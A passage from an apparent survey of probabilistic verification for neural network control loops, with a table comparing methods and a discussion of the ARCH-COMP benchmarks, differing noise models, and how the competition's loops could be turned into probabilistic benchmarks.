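| Splitting inputs or neurons | One pass through a network | Random inputs | Left out and counted, or sampled | One pass | 784 | Boxes or branches |
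| Gaussian mixtures | Proven bounds on F | Mostly additive | Kept | One time | 4 | Grid cells |
| Interval Markov chains | Proven bounds on F | Additive Gaussian, or others in pieces | Kept | Horizon | 5 | Grid cells |
| Sum-of-squares barriers | Polynomial, or a network between linear bounds | Known moments | Kept | Horizon | 6 | Semidefinite program |
| Neural certificates | Proven bounds on F | Gaussian, finite or Brownian | Kept, with a capped certificate | Horizon, or until the target | 5 | Boxes to check |
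| Perception tables | Finite table of reports | Measured error rates | Not applicable | Horizon | 2 | Labelled images |
| Interval belief structures | One pass through a network | Partly known | Need unbounded outer intervals | One pass | None yet | Number of intervals |
| Noise samples | Known, polynomial in the tests | Unknown, bounded | Excluded | Finite or infinite horizon | 6 | Samples |

The table leaves out computing times because the papers measured them on different problems and machines.

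### Shared benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, is the closest thing to a common test for neural control loops. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on the same 12 a year later. All the tools run on the same hardware, and neither report is intended to rank them.

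Both reports define their systems by the equation ẋ = f(x, u), which has no random term. The unicycle benchmark adds an acceleration error that is bounded by 10⁻⁴ but has no distribution. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the choices have no probabilities, unlike those in the study by Katz and colleagues. The competition puts stochastic models in a separate category, so its neural control results don't show how well any tool bounds a failure probability.

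Tools can solve different problems on the same benchmark. In ARCH-COMP, one tool, immrax, updates the network's output continuously, while the others hold it constant between samples. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this difference led to different results on two benchmarks.

Stochastic examples vary more. The two 2026 papers on noise samples use the same predator–prey equations, but one draws the noise from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation 0.15 and the other from a truncated Student's t with scale 0.03. The worst-case method finds no invariant set under the Gaussian noise, but under the Student's t noise it finds one that fills 66% of the safe set.

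Some direct comparisons exist. Li and colleagues ran their hulls and ProbStars on the same ACAS Xu property, Wang and Tsiotras ran BaB-prob and PV on the same four sets of problems, and Kong and colleagues reused two systems from Neustroev and colleagues. Only the last comparison involves a control loop with fresh noise. Researchers could turn the ARCH-COMP loops into probabilistic benchmarks by fixing the noise covariance, the horizon and the unsafe set. They would also have to state whether each listed noise parameter is a variance or a standard deviation, since several published results make sense under only one reading.
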